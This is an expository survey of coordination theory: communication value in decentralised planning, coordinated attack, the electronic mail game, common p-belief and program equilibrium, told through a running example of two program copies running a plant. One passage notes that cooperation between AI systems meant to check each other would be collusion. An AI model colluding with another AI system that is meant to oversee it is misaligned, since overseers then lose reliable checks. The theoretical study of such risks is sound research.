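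Oliehoek and colleagues computed that the best possible value over three steps without communication is 5.19. Both agents listen twice, and then each opens a door only if both of its sounds came from the same side. With the same payoffs and free, instant communication, the value works out to 13.02. The agents still listen twice, but they pool their four sounds and open the same door unless the sounds split evenly. They open the treasure door together 89% of the time, compared with 52% without communication, and they never open different doors. Communication therefore adds about 7.8, which is more than the agents can earn without it.

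If each sound reaches the other agent one step late, the value is about 8.8. By the third step, both agents know both of the first sounds, and each also knows its own second sound. The best plan is to open the door that the first sounds suggest is safe if they agree, and otherwise to listen. Each agent ignores its own second sound. That sound gives it more information about the tiger, but its partner doesn't know what it heard, and the risk that the two will act differently outweighs the gain.

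Oliehoek and colleagues prove that shortening a communication delay never lowers the best value a team can reach, because agents that receive information early can act as if it had arrived later. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) models a harder case, in which delays vary at random and the agents do not observe them, so a sender cannot tell when its partner has received the information.

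The tiger problem also shows that a planner can do worse if it assumes the agents will have information they won't have. Over four steps, the best strategy without communication has the agents listen three times before opening a door, and its value is 4.80. One approximate method that Oliehoek and colleagues tested assumes that the tiger's position will become visible after the next step. Its strategies have the agents open a door after only two matching sounds, with a value of 3.19.

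Shared random numbers can help agents that have little memory. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) gave agents with very small memories a shared random signal, and the values they reached rose greatly. The averaging argument still holds. Some fixed sequence of signals would do at least as well as random ones, but the agents would need memory to keep track of their place in it.

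### Free communication turns a team into one agent

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the model and prove that if communication is free, no joint protocol beats one in which every agent reports every observation. A team that shares all its observations can imitate any team that communicates differently, even through silence or lies. It knows the other team's strategies, so it can work out what each member would have said at every step, act exactly as that team would have acted, and do at least as well. The proof relies heavily on mutual prediction. Once the agents have each other's observations, their knowledge of strategies supplies everything else, and the team is equivalent to a single agent with all the sensors.

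In their classification, communication makes no difference to performance in two situations: when each agent's own observations reveal the full state of the world, and when nobody observes anything. In both, the joint protocol is enough because no agent has seen anything that the others haven't. The plant falls between these two situations.

The missing channel also makes good strategies harder to find. Bernstein and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the planning problem for two or more agents in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, planning for them probably takes doubly exponential time, while known algorithms for a single agent with imperfect sensors need only exponential time. Pynadath and Tambe show that free communication reduces the difficulty of planning for a team to that of planning for a single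 agent.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses an enormous grid and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, which must name a tile for it. The tiles must be the same if the positions are the same, and must fit if the positions are neighbours. An agent does not know its partner's position, so its tile has to work for every position the partner might have. The pair can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both use one consistent tiling of the entire grid. If they could compare positions, they would need tiles only for those two. Two copies of one program would always name the same tile for the same position, but their tiles for neighbouring positions might not fit. The CHSH game is a smaller problem with the same structure, since any two coins have a winning pair of answers but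 no list of answers wins for all of them.

These are worst-case results, and the plant problem is easy to solve, but even short problems can be hard. With the best of their methods, Oliehoek and colleagues solved the three-step tiger problem in 0.02 seconds, but the four-step problem took almost an hour and required them to evaluate about 300 million partial plans. Some special cases are easy at any size. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that if all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic, some set of linear rules is optimal.

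### Deciding when to send a message

Pynadath and Tambe also study a private event much like the fault, in which only one member of a team notices that the team has reached its goal, so the others may keep working for nothing. They compare two existing rules for that member. Under one, it always announces the news. Under the other, from a system called STEAM, it announces the news only if the probability that its teammates have missed the event, multiplied by the cost of their continuing, exceeds the cost of the message. In the plant, A knows that B has missed the fault and that the pair will forgo 10 if B keeps running, so under STEAM's rule A writes whenever a message costs less than 10, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

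For longer tasks, the rule is only an approximation. Pynadath and Tambe derive the exact condition under which sending the message at that moment is better than never sending it, by comparing the team's future rewards in the two cases, averaged over everything the teammates might have seen and done so far. The time to check this condition grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. They found that STEAM tends to communicate more than it should in a significant range of situations, a tendency that earlier work had treated as an anomaly.

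### What the models assume

All of these calculations assume that the agents know the probabilities. If the copies believe that *p* is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, they do nothing and earn 0, although they could earn 2.5 without a channel. If they believe it is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, B always shuts down and they lose 3.5 on average. Shared training does not prevent these mistakes, because two copies that learned the same wrong number will follow the same wrong plan. A perfect channel removes the problem, because shutting down together exactly when A reports a fault is the best plan for every value of *p*. The value of the channel as defined here leaves out this benefit, because it compares the best payoffs of agents that already know *p*.

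The models also assume common interests. Groves observes that standard team problems involve no conflict of interest, and so no incentive problem, but that an organisation's leaders may have employees who pursue quite different objectives. If A gained from having B's half shut down, A might report a fault that had not happened, and B would have to decide whether to believe the report.

Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly, and that all the agents know this. A can then shut down as soon as it has written to B, certain that B will do the same. If a message could go missing, A would have to weigh the 10 that the pair earns by shutting down together against the 5 that the pair loses if A shuts down alone.

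## Models of channels that sometimes fail

Real channels lose messages. If A's message about the fault can go missing, its arrival is a new event that only B sees. B can reply, but the reply can go missing too, and only A sees whether it arrives. In some models of this situation the agents can never act together, and in others an occasional loss hardly matters.

### Coordinated attack

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the best-known version of the problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if both attack at the same time, and a division that attacks alone is defeated. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who usually crosses the valley in an hour but may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's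 *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Suppose the northern general sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. He doesn't know that it arrived, so he waits for a reply. The southern general replies, but she knows he won't attack unless he gets her reply, so she waits for him to confirm that he did. The sender of each further confirmation has to wait in the same way.

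Halpern and Moses turn this story into a three-step proof. They call a joint protocol correct if neither general ever attacks alone under it. The first step shows that under a correct protocol, a joint attack is always common knowledge. The northern general's action depends only on his history, so if he attacks at some point, he attacks at every point where he has the same history. Because the protocol is correct, the southern general also attacks at all those points, so the northern general knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, the southern general knows it too. So whenever both attack, both know it. Since this holds at every point in the system, both also know that both know it, and so on without end.

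The second step assumes that communication is not guaranteed, which Halpern and Moses define by two conditions. At any time, it must be possible that no further messages will arrive. And an agent that has received nothing for a while must be unable to rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either. Under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge at some moment only if it would also have been common knowledge at that moment had no message arrived. Suppose the southern general received the last message that arrived. The northern general's history would be the same if that message had been lost. By the lemma about matching histories, the fact is common knowledge in both runs or in neither, and at least one fewer message arrives in the run where it was lost. Repeating the argument leads to a run in which no message arrives.

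The third step combines the first two. The generals start without a plan, so they don't attack if no message arrives, and in that case an attack cannot be common knowledge. The second step implies that it cannot be common knowledge in any other run, and the first step then implies that the generals never attack, even when every messenger gets through.

As in the earlier proofs, both generals already know the whole joint protocol, so predicting each other better would not help them. But the result applies only to correct protocols, and a protocol that sends one general into the valley alone once in a million nights is incorrect, however often it wins the battle. To decide whether such a protocol would be worth using, we need probabilities and payoffs.

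### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave a closely related problem both. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The right choice depends on which of two states the world is in, and only one player, the sender, observes the state. His result needs a loss larger than the reward and a usual state that is more likely than the rare one. Here is one example:

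| | Both play safe | Both take the risk | Only one takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state (0.6) | 1 each | 0 each | −2 for that player, 0 for the other |
| Rare state (0.4) | 0 each | 1 each | −2 for that player, 0 for the other |

In the rare state, the sender's computer automatically sends a message to the receiver's. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends at the first loss, after 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

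In any equilibrium where the sender plays safe in the usual state, both players always play safe. This holds even after a long exchange, when taking the risk seems the obvious choice because both players know that the state is the rare one, both know that both know it, and so on up to a high level. *Rubinstein’s Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022) sets out the argument step by step. With the numbers above, it goes as follows.

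If the receiver's computer has sent nothing, either the state is usual or the first message got lost. The state is usual with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 99.3%, and in that state the sender plays safe, so the receiver plays safe too.

Suppose the sender's computer has sent exactly one message. Either that message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So the chance that the receiver heard nothing, and is playing safe, is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50.25%. Even if the receiver takes the risk when the message arrives, the sender would earn −2 × 0.5025 + 1 × 0.4975 = −0.51 on average by taking it too. Playing safe earns 0, so the sender plays safe.

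A receiver whose computer has sent one message faces the same odds. It is slightly more likely that this message got lost than that it arrived and the next one got lost. If it got lost, the sender's computer has sent only one message, and the sender plays safe. So the receiver plays safe too, and the argument continues through every possible number of messages.

The players therefore earn 0.6 on average, the same as they would with no channel. Lederman (2017) points out in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that the game has another equilibrium, in which both players take the risk whatever happens. In that equilibrium they earn only 0.4.

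### One message and no reply

Suppose instead that the sender's computer sends one message in the rare state and the receiver's computer never replies. The sender takes the risk whenever the state is rare, and the receiver takes it if the message arrives. The players earn 1 each in the usual state. In the rare state, they earn 1 each if the message arrives, which happens 99% of the time. If it doesn't, the sender loses 2 and the receiver earns 0. The sender earns 0.6 + 0.396 − 0.008 = 0.988 on average, and the receiver earns 0.6 + 0.396 = 0.996.

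Neither player can gain by deviating. A receiver who gets the message knows that the sender is taking the risk, and one who gets no message is 99.3% sure that the state is usual. In the rare state, the sender earns 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 on average by taking the risk and 0 by playing safe.

The automatic replies destroy this equilibrium because they make a sender who gets no reply less sure that the message arrived. The sender knows that either the message or the reply was lost, so the chance that the message arrived is below a half, compared with 99% if the computers could not reply. The players would do better without the replies, even though the replies carry true information and sending them carries no penalty.

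Stopping the exchange at any fixed length also helps. Lederman reports Rubinstein's observation that limiting the number of messages creates new equilibria in which the players take the risk when the message count is high enough. For example, if the exchange always ends after the receiver's computer sends one reply, the sender can take the risk only after getting the reply, and the receiver can take it after getting the message. The sender then earns about 0.992 and the receiver about 0.984. Together they earn slightly less than with no reply, and the receiver now bears the risk of a loss.

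Players who know each other's strategies therefore need only one message instead of an endless series. The receiver can act on one message because she knows what the sender will do after sending it, and the sender can act because he knows how she will respond if it arrives. They still need one, because without any message the receiver observes the same thing in both states and the players earn 0.6 again.

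In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator, rather than one of the players, informs both players symmetrically about the state. They can then coordinate on the riskier action if messages fail rarely enough relative to the payoffs. If the mediator sent each player one message with a 1% chance of loss, for instance, a player who received theirs would be 99% sure that the other had too. The paper concludes that the communication protocol and the channel's reliability relative to the payoffs matter more than how many levels of knowledge the players reach.

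### Repeating a message or waiting for a reply

Suppose each message from A to B in the plant arrives 90% of the time. A shuts down whenever there is a fault, and B shuts down if it gets the message. When there is a fault, they earn 10 with probability 0.9 and lose 5 with probability 0.1, which is 8.5 on average. Faults occur a tenth of the time, so the pair earns 0.85 per decision, compared with 1 with a perfect channel and 0 with no channel.

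A can improve on this by sending the message three times. If the losses are independent, B misses all three copies in one of every thousand faults, and the pair earns 0.1 × (9.99 − 0.005) = 0.9985. If the losses have a common cause, such as a cut cable, repetition helps less, and it doesn't help at all if the copies always arrive or fail together.

A might instead wait for an acknowledgement before shutting down. Then both shut down only if the message and the reply both arrive, which happens in 81% of faults. In another 9%, B gets the message but its reply is lost, so B shuts down alone. The pair earns 0.1 × (8.1 − 0.45) = 0.765, less than with a single message and no reply. Waiting lowers the chance that one copy shuts down alone only from 10% to 9%, and it makes a joint shutdown depend on two deliveries. If B also waited for A to confirm the reply, the pair would earn about 0.69. Each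 further message they require multiplies their payoff by 0.9.

An acknowledgement is still useful for deciding whether to resend the message. Suppose A shuts down in any case and sends the message up to three times, stopping as soon as it receives an acknowledgement from B. The chance that B receives none of the messages is the same as before, so the pair still earns 0.9985. But A and B together now send an average of about 2.3 messages per fault, including acknowledgements, instead of 3. The drawback is that A needs enough time to wait for a reply before each resend.

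### Common p-belief

In these examples, the agents coordinate well without common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) explains why by replacing knowledge with a weaker condition, common *p*-belief. An event is common *p*-belief when each agent believes with probability at least *p* that it has occurred, believes with probability at least *p* that all the agents believe this, and so on at every further level (Kajii and Morris, 1997, *Common p-Belief*).

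An endless list of conditions is hard to check, but Monderer and Samet proved that a single condition is equivalent to the whole list. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if a *p*-evident event has happened, and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p* whenever that event happens.

When there is a fault in the plant and A's message reaches B, B is certain of both, because A writes only when there is a fault. A gives the two together a probability of 0.9. This combined event is therefore 0.9-evident, and whenever it happens, the fault is common 0.9-belief. The probabilities don't shrink from level to level because every level follows from the same event. If the message gets lost, A still believes with probability 0.9 that it arrived.

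*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) considers payoffs that make it best for each player to play their part in a plan whenever they are at least *p* sure that the others will play theirs. It shows that there is an equilibrium in which all the players follow the plan whenever it is common p-belief that these are the payoffs.

In the rare state of the electronic mail game, taking the risk is worthwhile if the chance that the partner does too is more than 2/3, since the expected payoff at 2/3 is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. With one message and no reply, the rare state is common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives, so the players can coordinate. With automatic replies, suppose the players agree to take the risk once their message counts reach some minimum. A player whose count has just reached it believes with probability of only about 0.4975 that the partner's count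 has too. The rare state is therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.4975, which is below the 2/3 needed to make the risk worthwhile.

The threshold in the plant is much lower. If there is a fault and B shuts down with probability *q*, A earns 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) by shutting down and −5*q* by running, so it should shut down if *q* is above 1/4. Suppose the copies exchanged automatic replies, with a 10% loss rate, and A got no reply to its first message. A would put the probability that its message arrived at 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, and would still do better to shut down, so automatic replies would not undo the simple plan. The threshold is lower because A loses as much as B does when B shuts down alone, which gives A a reason to join in even when it is unsure that B will shut down. In the electronic mail game, a player who plays safe loses nothing when the partner takes the risk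 alone.

### Randomised attack

So far, message losses have been random. An engineer may want a guarantee that holds for any pattern of losses, as if an enemy chose which messages to destroy. Sending three copies doesn't help then, because the enemy can destroy all three.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse a version of coordinated attack in which the generals can toss coins. In each of *R* rounds, every general sends a message to every other. Each general starts either willing or unwilling to attack. If any is unwilling, none may attack, and if all are willing and every message arrives, they must all attack. An adversary decides who is willing and which messages get lost, but cannot see the coin tosses. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a protocol under which the chance that some attack and others don't is at most 1/*R*.

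In their protocol, one general secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to *R*, called the key, and includes it in every message. Each general also tracks its information level. A general reaches level 1 by hearing from all the others, level 2 by hearing that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. At the end, a general attacks if it knows that everyone is willing and its level is at least the key. Two generals' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the key equals the higher of the two.

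Suppose there are ten rounds. Every message sent in the first four rounds arrives, only one general receives a message in the fifth, and nothing arrives after that. The generals finish at levels 5 and 4. If the key is 4 or less, both attack, which happens 40% of the time. If it is 5, one attacks alone, which happens 10% of the time. Otherwise neither attacks. The adversary doesn't know the key, so it can't tell when to cut communication.

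Varghese and Lynch had shown that no protocol could push the chance of disagreement below 1/(*R* + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise this lower limit to 1/*R*, closing the small gap that remained. For two generals, the reasoning resembles the proof for coordinated attack. It starts with a run in which both are willing and every message arrives, so both attack for certain. It then removes the last message to the southern general. The northern general's view does not change, so he still attacks for certain, and she must attack with a probability of at least 1 minus the permitted chance of disagreement. Next, it removes the messages to the northern general that could not have influenced anything she has heard. Her view stays the same, but he now has one round less of information than she does, and his probability can fall by the same amount again. After *R* such steps, one general has heard nothing.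 That general can't rule out that the other is unwilling, so the probability of attacking must be zero. Since the probability falls from 1 to 0 in *R* steps, the permitted chance of disagreement must be at least 1/*R*.

They also show that information levels correspond to finite levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Each extra level adds only a little reliability, so the generals need a thousand rounds to bring the chance of disagreement down to 0.1%. The plant reached the same figure with three copies of one message, because no adversary was choosing which copies were lost.

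### Messages that always arrive, but late

A channel may also deliver every message but with an uncertain delay. Under the traditional definition, this uncertainty prevents common knowledge, because all the agents would have to gain it at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) note in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that by this standard two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take slightly different times to register the handshake.

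They propose a new definition that ties each agent's knowledge to an event at that agent's own location. For example, A sends B a note by carrier pigeon, which takes between seven and eight hours and always arrives. When A sends the note, A knows that B will know, on receiving it, that A knew the content when sending it, and so on. Under this definition, the content is common knowledge between A at sending and B at receipt, although the two events are hours apart. The definition requires what they call co-occurrence, meaning that in every possible history either both events happen or neither does.

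In Gonczarowski and Moses's example of an attack, one general learns around noon whether conditions will be good at sundown. Her emissary is certain to reach the other general, but takes one to two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock. Traditional common knowledge would not arise before sundown, which is too late. But the first general can start to prepare when she sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives, and both will be ready in time. Gonczarowski and Moses concede that this is clear without a theory of knowledge. They use the definition to characterise when an equilibrium with a joint attack exists in a large family of such games, however the generals communicate.

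This result depends on guaranteed delivery. If the pigeon might die on the way, A's sending and B's receiving no longer co-occur, and Gonczarowski and Moses say that their definition does not solve the coordination problem in the electronic mail game. For cases where the loss from a mistake is finite, they replace common knowledge with common p-belief at the same pair of events. In the plant example, where the channel delivers a message with probability 0.9, A and B have common 0.9-belief in the fault, A when it sends the message and B when it receives it.

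### Do agents need common knowledge to coordinate?

People coordinate without common knowledge, although many economists and computer scientists have concluded from coordinated attack and the electronic mail game that coordination requires it. Common knowledge allows no doubt at all. If A thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that B missed a message, A doesn't know that B has it, so its contents are not common knowledge. Doubts of this size are always present, so if coordination required common knowledge, people could hardly ever coordinate.

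The generals can do what the sender in the single-message game does. If 1% of messengers fail and both generals think victory is worth the small risk of disaster, the northern general writes "I will attack at noon" and does so. The southern general attacks if she gets the message. She doesn't have to guess which of several plans he is following, because he has told her and has no reason to mislead her.

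Accepting a protocol that usually works changes the problem, because Gray's generals wanted certainty. Similarly, a program that usually predicts correctly whether other programs will stop doesn't solve the halting problem. Halpern and Moses's theorem still holds, but it is about guarantees, and it doesn't show that sensible generals would stay in their camps.

The generals don't need to be certain that they share a language either. A high common p-belief that "noon" means noon is enough for the southern general to understand the message, and two copies of one program have something close to that from the start. This answers another reply, that the southern general understands the message only because both generals know the same language and know that they do, which looks like common knowledge.

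The electronic mail game is a harder case, because its players weigh risks and still fail to coordinate. Yet it would be odd if two friends could not rationally agree on a restaurant by phone because their phones showed whether each message and confirmation had been seen. The players could avoid this failure by ignoring the exact count. Suppose neither distinguishes between counts of five or more, and both take the risk at any such count. A sender who knows only that his computer has sent at least five messages is 99% sure that the receiver's has too, since this requires only that his fifth message arrived. This blocks the induction, which needs a player who notices that the count is exactly five. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and larger numbers of players, and may hold if the players choose whether to communicate.

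Lederman argues that the result depends on a different assumption, the generals' common belief that they are rational, where a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. If the generals believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level, however high, they can rationally attack without common belief that they will. For example, suppose each general at first worries that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless. Each then sends and receives one message that says "I will attack only if I believe that you will". They now believe in each other's rationality up to the second level but not the third, and on some ways of filling in the story, they can rationally attack.

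He does the same for a version of the electronic mail game in which 10% of messages get lost and playing safe always earns 0. One possible kind of sender takes the risk after a single message, even though he loses about 0.58 on average by doing so. If the receiver assigns a probability of 0.6 to facing such a sender, she expects to gain about 0.37 by taking the risk after she receives a message, so it is rational for her to take it. Other players can then rationally take the risk after two messages. A small suspicion of irrationality is enough to stop the induction. Lederman adds that in experiments on similar games, first-time players often take the risk after only a few messages, and that models in which players reason to a limited depth explain this behaviour better.

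Lederman considers the objection that the paradox would return if we stipulated that the generals have common belief in their rationality. He accepts that such generals could not attack, but concludes only that real people who rationally attack must lack this common belief.

That answer works less well for copies of a program. Two copies that know each other's code have no reason to suspect each other of being fanatics, so they lack the doubt that lets Lederman's generals attack. If each copy maximises its own payoff at every count, and both know this, the induction holds and they always play safe. Two people who know less about each other's reasoning could do better in the same game. The copies can avoid always playing safe if they have a common payoff like the one in the plant, or if a designer gives them a joint protocol that responds to the first message and ignores the count. But a sender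 who gets no reply would do better to play safe than to follow that protocol, so it works only if the program is bound to carry it out.

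## Game theory of agents that read each other's code

A sender in the electronic mail game who gets no reply would rather abandon the agreed protocol than follow it, so the protocol works only if he cannot back out. Game theorists model players who cannot back out by having each one submit a program that plays the game for them and can read the other programs' source code before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Unlike the theory of teams, it allows the players to have conflicting interests.

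### Cooperating with a copy

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give each player these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so ordinary players both defect and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

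Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*) call equilibria that rely on matching code very brittle, because one extra space is enough to make two programs that do the same thing defect against each other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. With a small probability, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the opponent's action.

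Suppose the small probability is 1%. When two copies meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. After about a hundred levels on average, one of these runs cooperates without looking. Each run above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate in the real game. A program that always defects gets 3 in one game out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.03, compared with the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

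Other programs look for a proof instead of running a simulation. One that Duclaux and colleagues study cooperates only if it can prove, in a limited number of symbols, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough. A theorem in logic shows that the proof exists, even though each copy seems to need the other's proof first. Against some other opponents, nobody knows what the program will do, because the answer depends on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be. So an agent can have another's complete source code and still be unable to work out the other's behaviour in the time available. A longer search could resolve that uncertainty, but B could not learn what A's sensor registered however long it searched.

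### Reading code as a channel

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know the whole payoff table, and the only private event is each player's choice of program. Program equilibrium works because reading the code reveals that choice to the other program.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a precise version of this for programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, such as the results of some tests. If each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes, then the outcomes of program equilibria (without randomising) are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. The reasoning is the same as in the indistinguishability lemma, applied to the choice of program, because an opponent cannot reward or punish a difference it cannot observe.

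Duclaux and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight programs. Each program receives a signal that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which opponent it faces, and it cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. When the required probability is 0.8 and the signal removes 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches full cooperation. They are interested in this partly because cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion. They acknowledge that the results depend on which programs they include.

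A program learns only which program it faces, even from a signal that removes all the uncertainty. The two copies in the plant know this from the start, but neither knows what the other has observed.

### Running a program without its input

Suppose B's designer uses Oesterheld's idea and programs B to simulate A and copy the simulated action. A's program shuts down if its sensor registers a fault. To run that program, B must supply a sensor reading, but it does not have A's.

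B's simulation reproduces A's program perfectly, but B has to supply the reading it runs on. If B supplies its own reading, which is always normal, the simulated A keeps running every time, and so does B. If B instead makes up a reading at the known base rate, the simulated A shuts down 10% of the time, independently of the real faults. When there is a fault, the real A shuts down and B joins it a tenth of the time, which earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. When there is none, B shuts down alone a tenth of the time, which earns −0.5. The average is 0.1 × (−3.5) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.8, which is worse than the −0.5 the pair would earn if B never shut down, or the 0 it would earn if both did nothing.

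A related argument does not require agents to read each other's code. The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If reason dictates an answer, they will all reach it, so they will all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating together is better. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends this to asymmetric games, for players who predict one another correctly in every possible world. But Hofstadter's argument is about thinkers "faced with the same situation". If both copies in the plant knew of a fault, the argument would imply that both should shut down. When only A knows, they face different situations, and B, reasoning correctly, concludes that it should keep running.

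Fourny introduces the subject with the telepathic Betazoids of *Star Trek*, for whom the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a dilemma, and then explains that Hofstadter's players can do without telepathy if they apply the same logic to the same assumptions. Telepaths and perfect reasoners do equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the plant, however, B would learn of the fault by telepathy but not by reasoning like A.

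### Private coin flips

An agent can also create a private event by tossing a coin. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. They find that simulation can make both players better off, though in some games it makes both worse off. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study the case where the simulated agent has a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict.

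Suppose a robot uses a private random number generator to choose its moves in rock, paper, scissors. Simulating the robot shows only that it plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help an opponent beat it. An opponent that could also predict the generator's output would win every time.

The difference also matters when both sides could gain. In one of their examples, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment. If she walks out, both get nothing. If she trusts the robot, it can share the profit, giving each of them $20,000, or steal her $100,000 for Bob. Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that steals, so Alice walks out.

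If Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which she pays to simulate the robot four times out of five and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bob sends a thief one time in fifty. Alice earns $17,600 on average and Bob earns $20,000. If she simulated every time, Bob would never send a thief, so she could save the fee by not simulating. He would then be tempted to send one.

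If the simulation shows only the robot's probabilities, this equilibrium disappears. Bob can send a robot that cooperates with probability 5/6. Alice sees that trusting it earns 5/6 × 20,000 − 1/6 × 100,000 = 0 on average, which is just enough for her to go ahead but does not cover the cost of the simulation. So she has no reason to simulate, Bob has no reason to be honest, and she walks out again. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting.

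Simulation does help in some other games. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot with a smaller stake, which would earn each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and lose her $25,000 if it doesn't. She would choose the smaller stake if the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, so Bob has a reason to keep the rate at that level. When simulation is cheap enough, both make a profit. In some games, players do better if simulation reveals only probabilities, because the simulated player will not cooperate without some privacy.

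Whether simulating an agent reveals the result of a coin toss depends on when the coin is tossed. Suppose Alice must meet Bob's robot at either the station or the harbour. If Bob tosses a coin to choose the place and then sends a robot programmed to go there, Alice can simulate the robot and go to the same place. If the robot tosses its own coin on the way, she learns only that the two places are equally likely.

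After B has simulated A's code, B cannot see the result of a coin A flips or a fault A's sensor registers. By the averaging argument, a team can do just as well without private coins, but it needs the sensor because the right action depends on what the sensor registers.

### Source code, snapshots and live access

People who call two agents "transparent" to each other may mean that each can read the other's code, that each has a copy of the other's memory, or that each can look into the other while it runs. Suppose a fault occurs in the plant at noon, and B must act immediately afterwards:

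| What B can read | What B can work out about A | Does B learn of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A's source code | What A would do for each sensor reading | No |
| The code and a copy of A's memory from 11:59 | The above, and everything A had retained by 11:59 | No |
| The code and A's memory as A runs | The above, and the sensor reading at noon | Yes |

Programs often calculate "random" numbers from a stored starting number, called a seed. If A does this and the seed is in B's copy of A's memory, B can predict all of A's later coin tosses, so they are no longer private. But B cannot calculate the sensor reading from the copy, because the reading comes from outside A after B receives the copy.

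However, the copy may give B evidence about the fault, as the storm outside B's window did. Suppose A's half vibrates before 80% of faults and 5% of the time when no fault follows, and the copy from 11:59 includes the vibration reading. B can then shut down whenever the copy shows vibration, and A, which knows what B has read, can shut down too if there is a fault. The pair earns 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.575 on average, more than half the value of a perfect channel.

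Live access to A's reading gives the pair the full value of 1, but that access is by definition a communication channel, whether A sends the reading or B fetches it. A connection that B must query, or that takes a minute to respond, has the same overhead and delays as a message.

The boundary between code and memory may also be hard to find in practice. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend program equilibrium to players with private information. They warn that a player who shares source code may reveal any private information it contains. They suggest building agents in modules, so that a player could show the part that determines its strategy and hide the rest.

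### Reasons to lie

So far A has always wanted B to know about the fault. Suppose instead that the copies have different owners and an insurer compensates A's owner for lost output. When both halves shut down without a fault, A's owner gains 2 instead of losing 10. The other payoffs are unchanged, and A can send B a message.

If A's sensor feeds directly into A's program, B can read the program, check that it reports faults honestly and trust a message it would otherwise have to doubt. But if A's owner sees the sensor first and can give the program a false reading, he will claim a fault every time, because when there is no fault he earns 2 by claiming one and 0 by telling the truth. The messages are then the same whether or not there is a fault, so B learns nothing from them. If B believed them, it would shut down every time and earn −8 on average, so it ignores them and both agents go back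 to doing nothing. B can still see from A's code that A reports its input faithfully, but it can't tell whether the owner has falsified that input.

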